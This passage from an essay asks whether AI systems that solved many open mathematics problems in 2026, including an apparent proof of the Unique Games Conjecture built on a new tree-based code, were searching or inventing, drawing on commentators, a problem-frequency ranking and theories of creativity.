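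In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026) reduced this difficulty by ranking problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Because the ranking reflects mathematicians' own interest, these are unlikely to be neglected questions, though a frequently mentioned problem isn't always an important one.

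### Search or invention?

*Mathocalypse* (Stewartson, 2026), a commentary by a technologist, argues that these results required no invention. It describes them as brute force, in which thousands of chatbots "persistently try infinite combinations of existing math constructs" until a sequence of steps passes every check. Formal mathematics suits this method because a computer can check each step. A system can therefore fail thousands of times before it succeeds, as it can when it searches for programs that solve a grid puzzle.

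Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is good evidence against the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, though it doesn't show how models found their proofs. AI might be expected to do best at counterexamples because a computer can test candidates one after another. For example, a single even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes would refute the claim that every such number is.

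Trying every possible proof is also impossible. If a proof takes 50 steps and there are 100 possible moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding solutions to ten problems took about $2,000 worth of computing at the prices of its existing model. Astra tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so it must have been good at picking out promising ones.

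The search view is more defensible if it means that models search selectively, guided by what they learned from existing mathematics. But Kaplan and Simon described human insight as a kind of search too, so describing a model's work as search doesn't rule out invention. It is more useful to ask whether the model only rearranged methods that mathematicians already had.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best-documented case. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that, if the hardest problems of this type have no fast solution, as most experts assume, then no efficient general method can tell puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. Attempts to prove it relied on codes, which write out an answer at greater length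 so that a checker can notice most errors by reading only a few places.

Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, describes a three-hour lecture on the proof, given by Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. Earlier attempts used two standard codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck on their limitations. OpenAI's model found a new code, based on trees, that avoids those limitations. Aaronson had already reported in an October post, *The Mathocalypse*, that Moshkovitz considered the proof's construction completely new.

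Her opinion carries weight because she knew the existing methods and where they failed. The tree-based code looks like invention in the ordinary sense of the word, because it is hard to describe as a rearrangement of the existing methods unless every new mathematical object counts as a rearrangement of older ones, in which case the same is true of human mathematics.

In Boden's terms, the result fits exploratory creativity better than transformational creativity. The model found something new, but people had already posed the question and set out the general plan of using codes. Changing the field would mean, for example, introducing a concept that leads mathematicians to ask questions they had no way of asking before. Such a change is usually clear only years later. Specialists are still writing up the Unique Games proof in a form that others can follow, and one early sign would be their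 using the tree-based code on problems that the model was never asked to solve.
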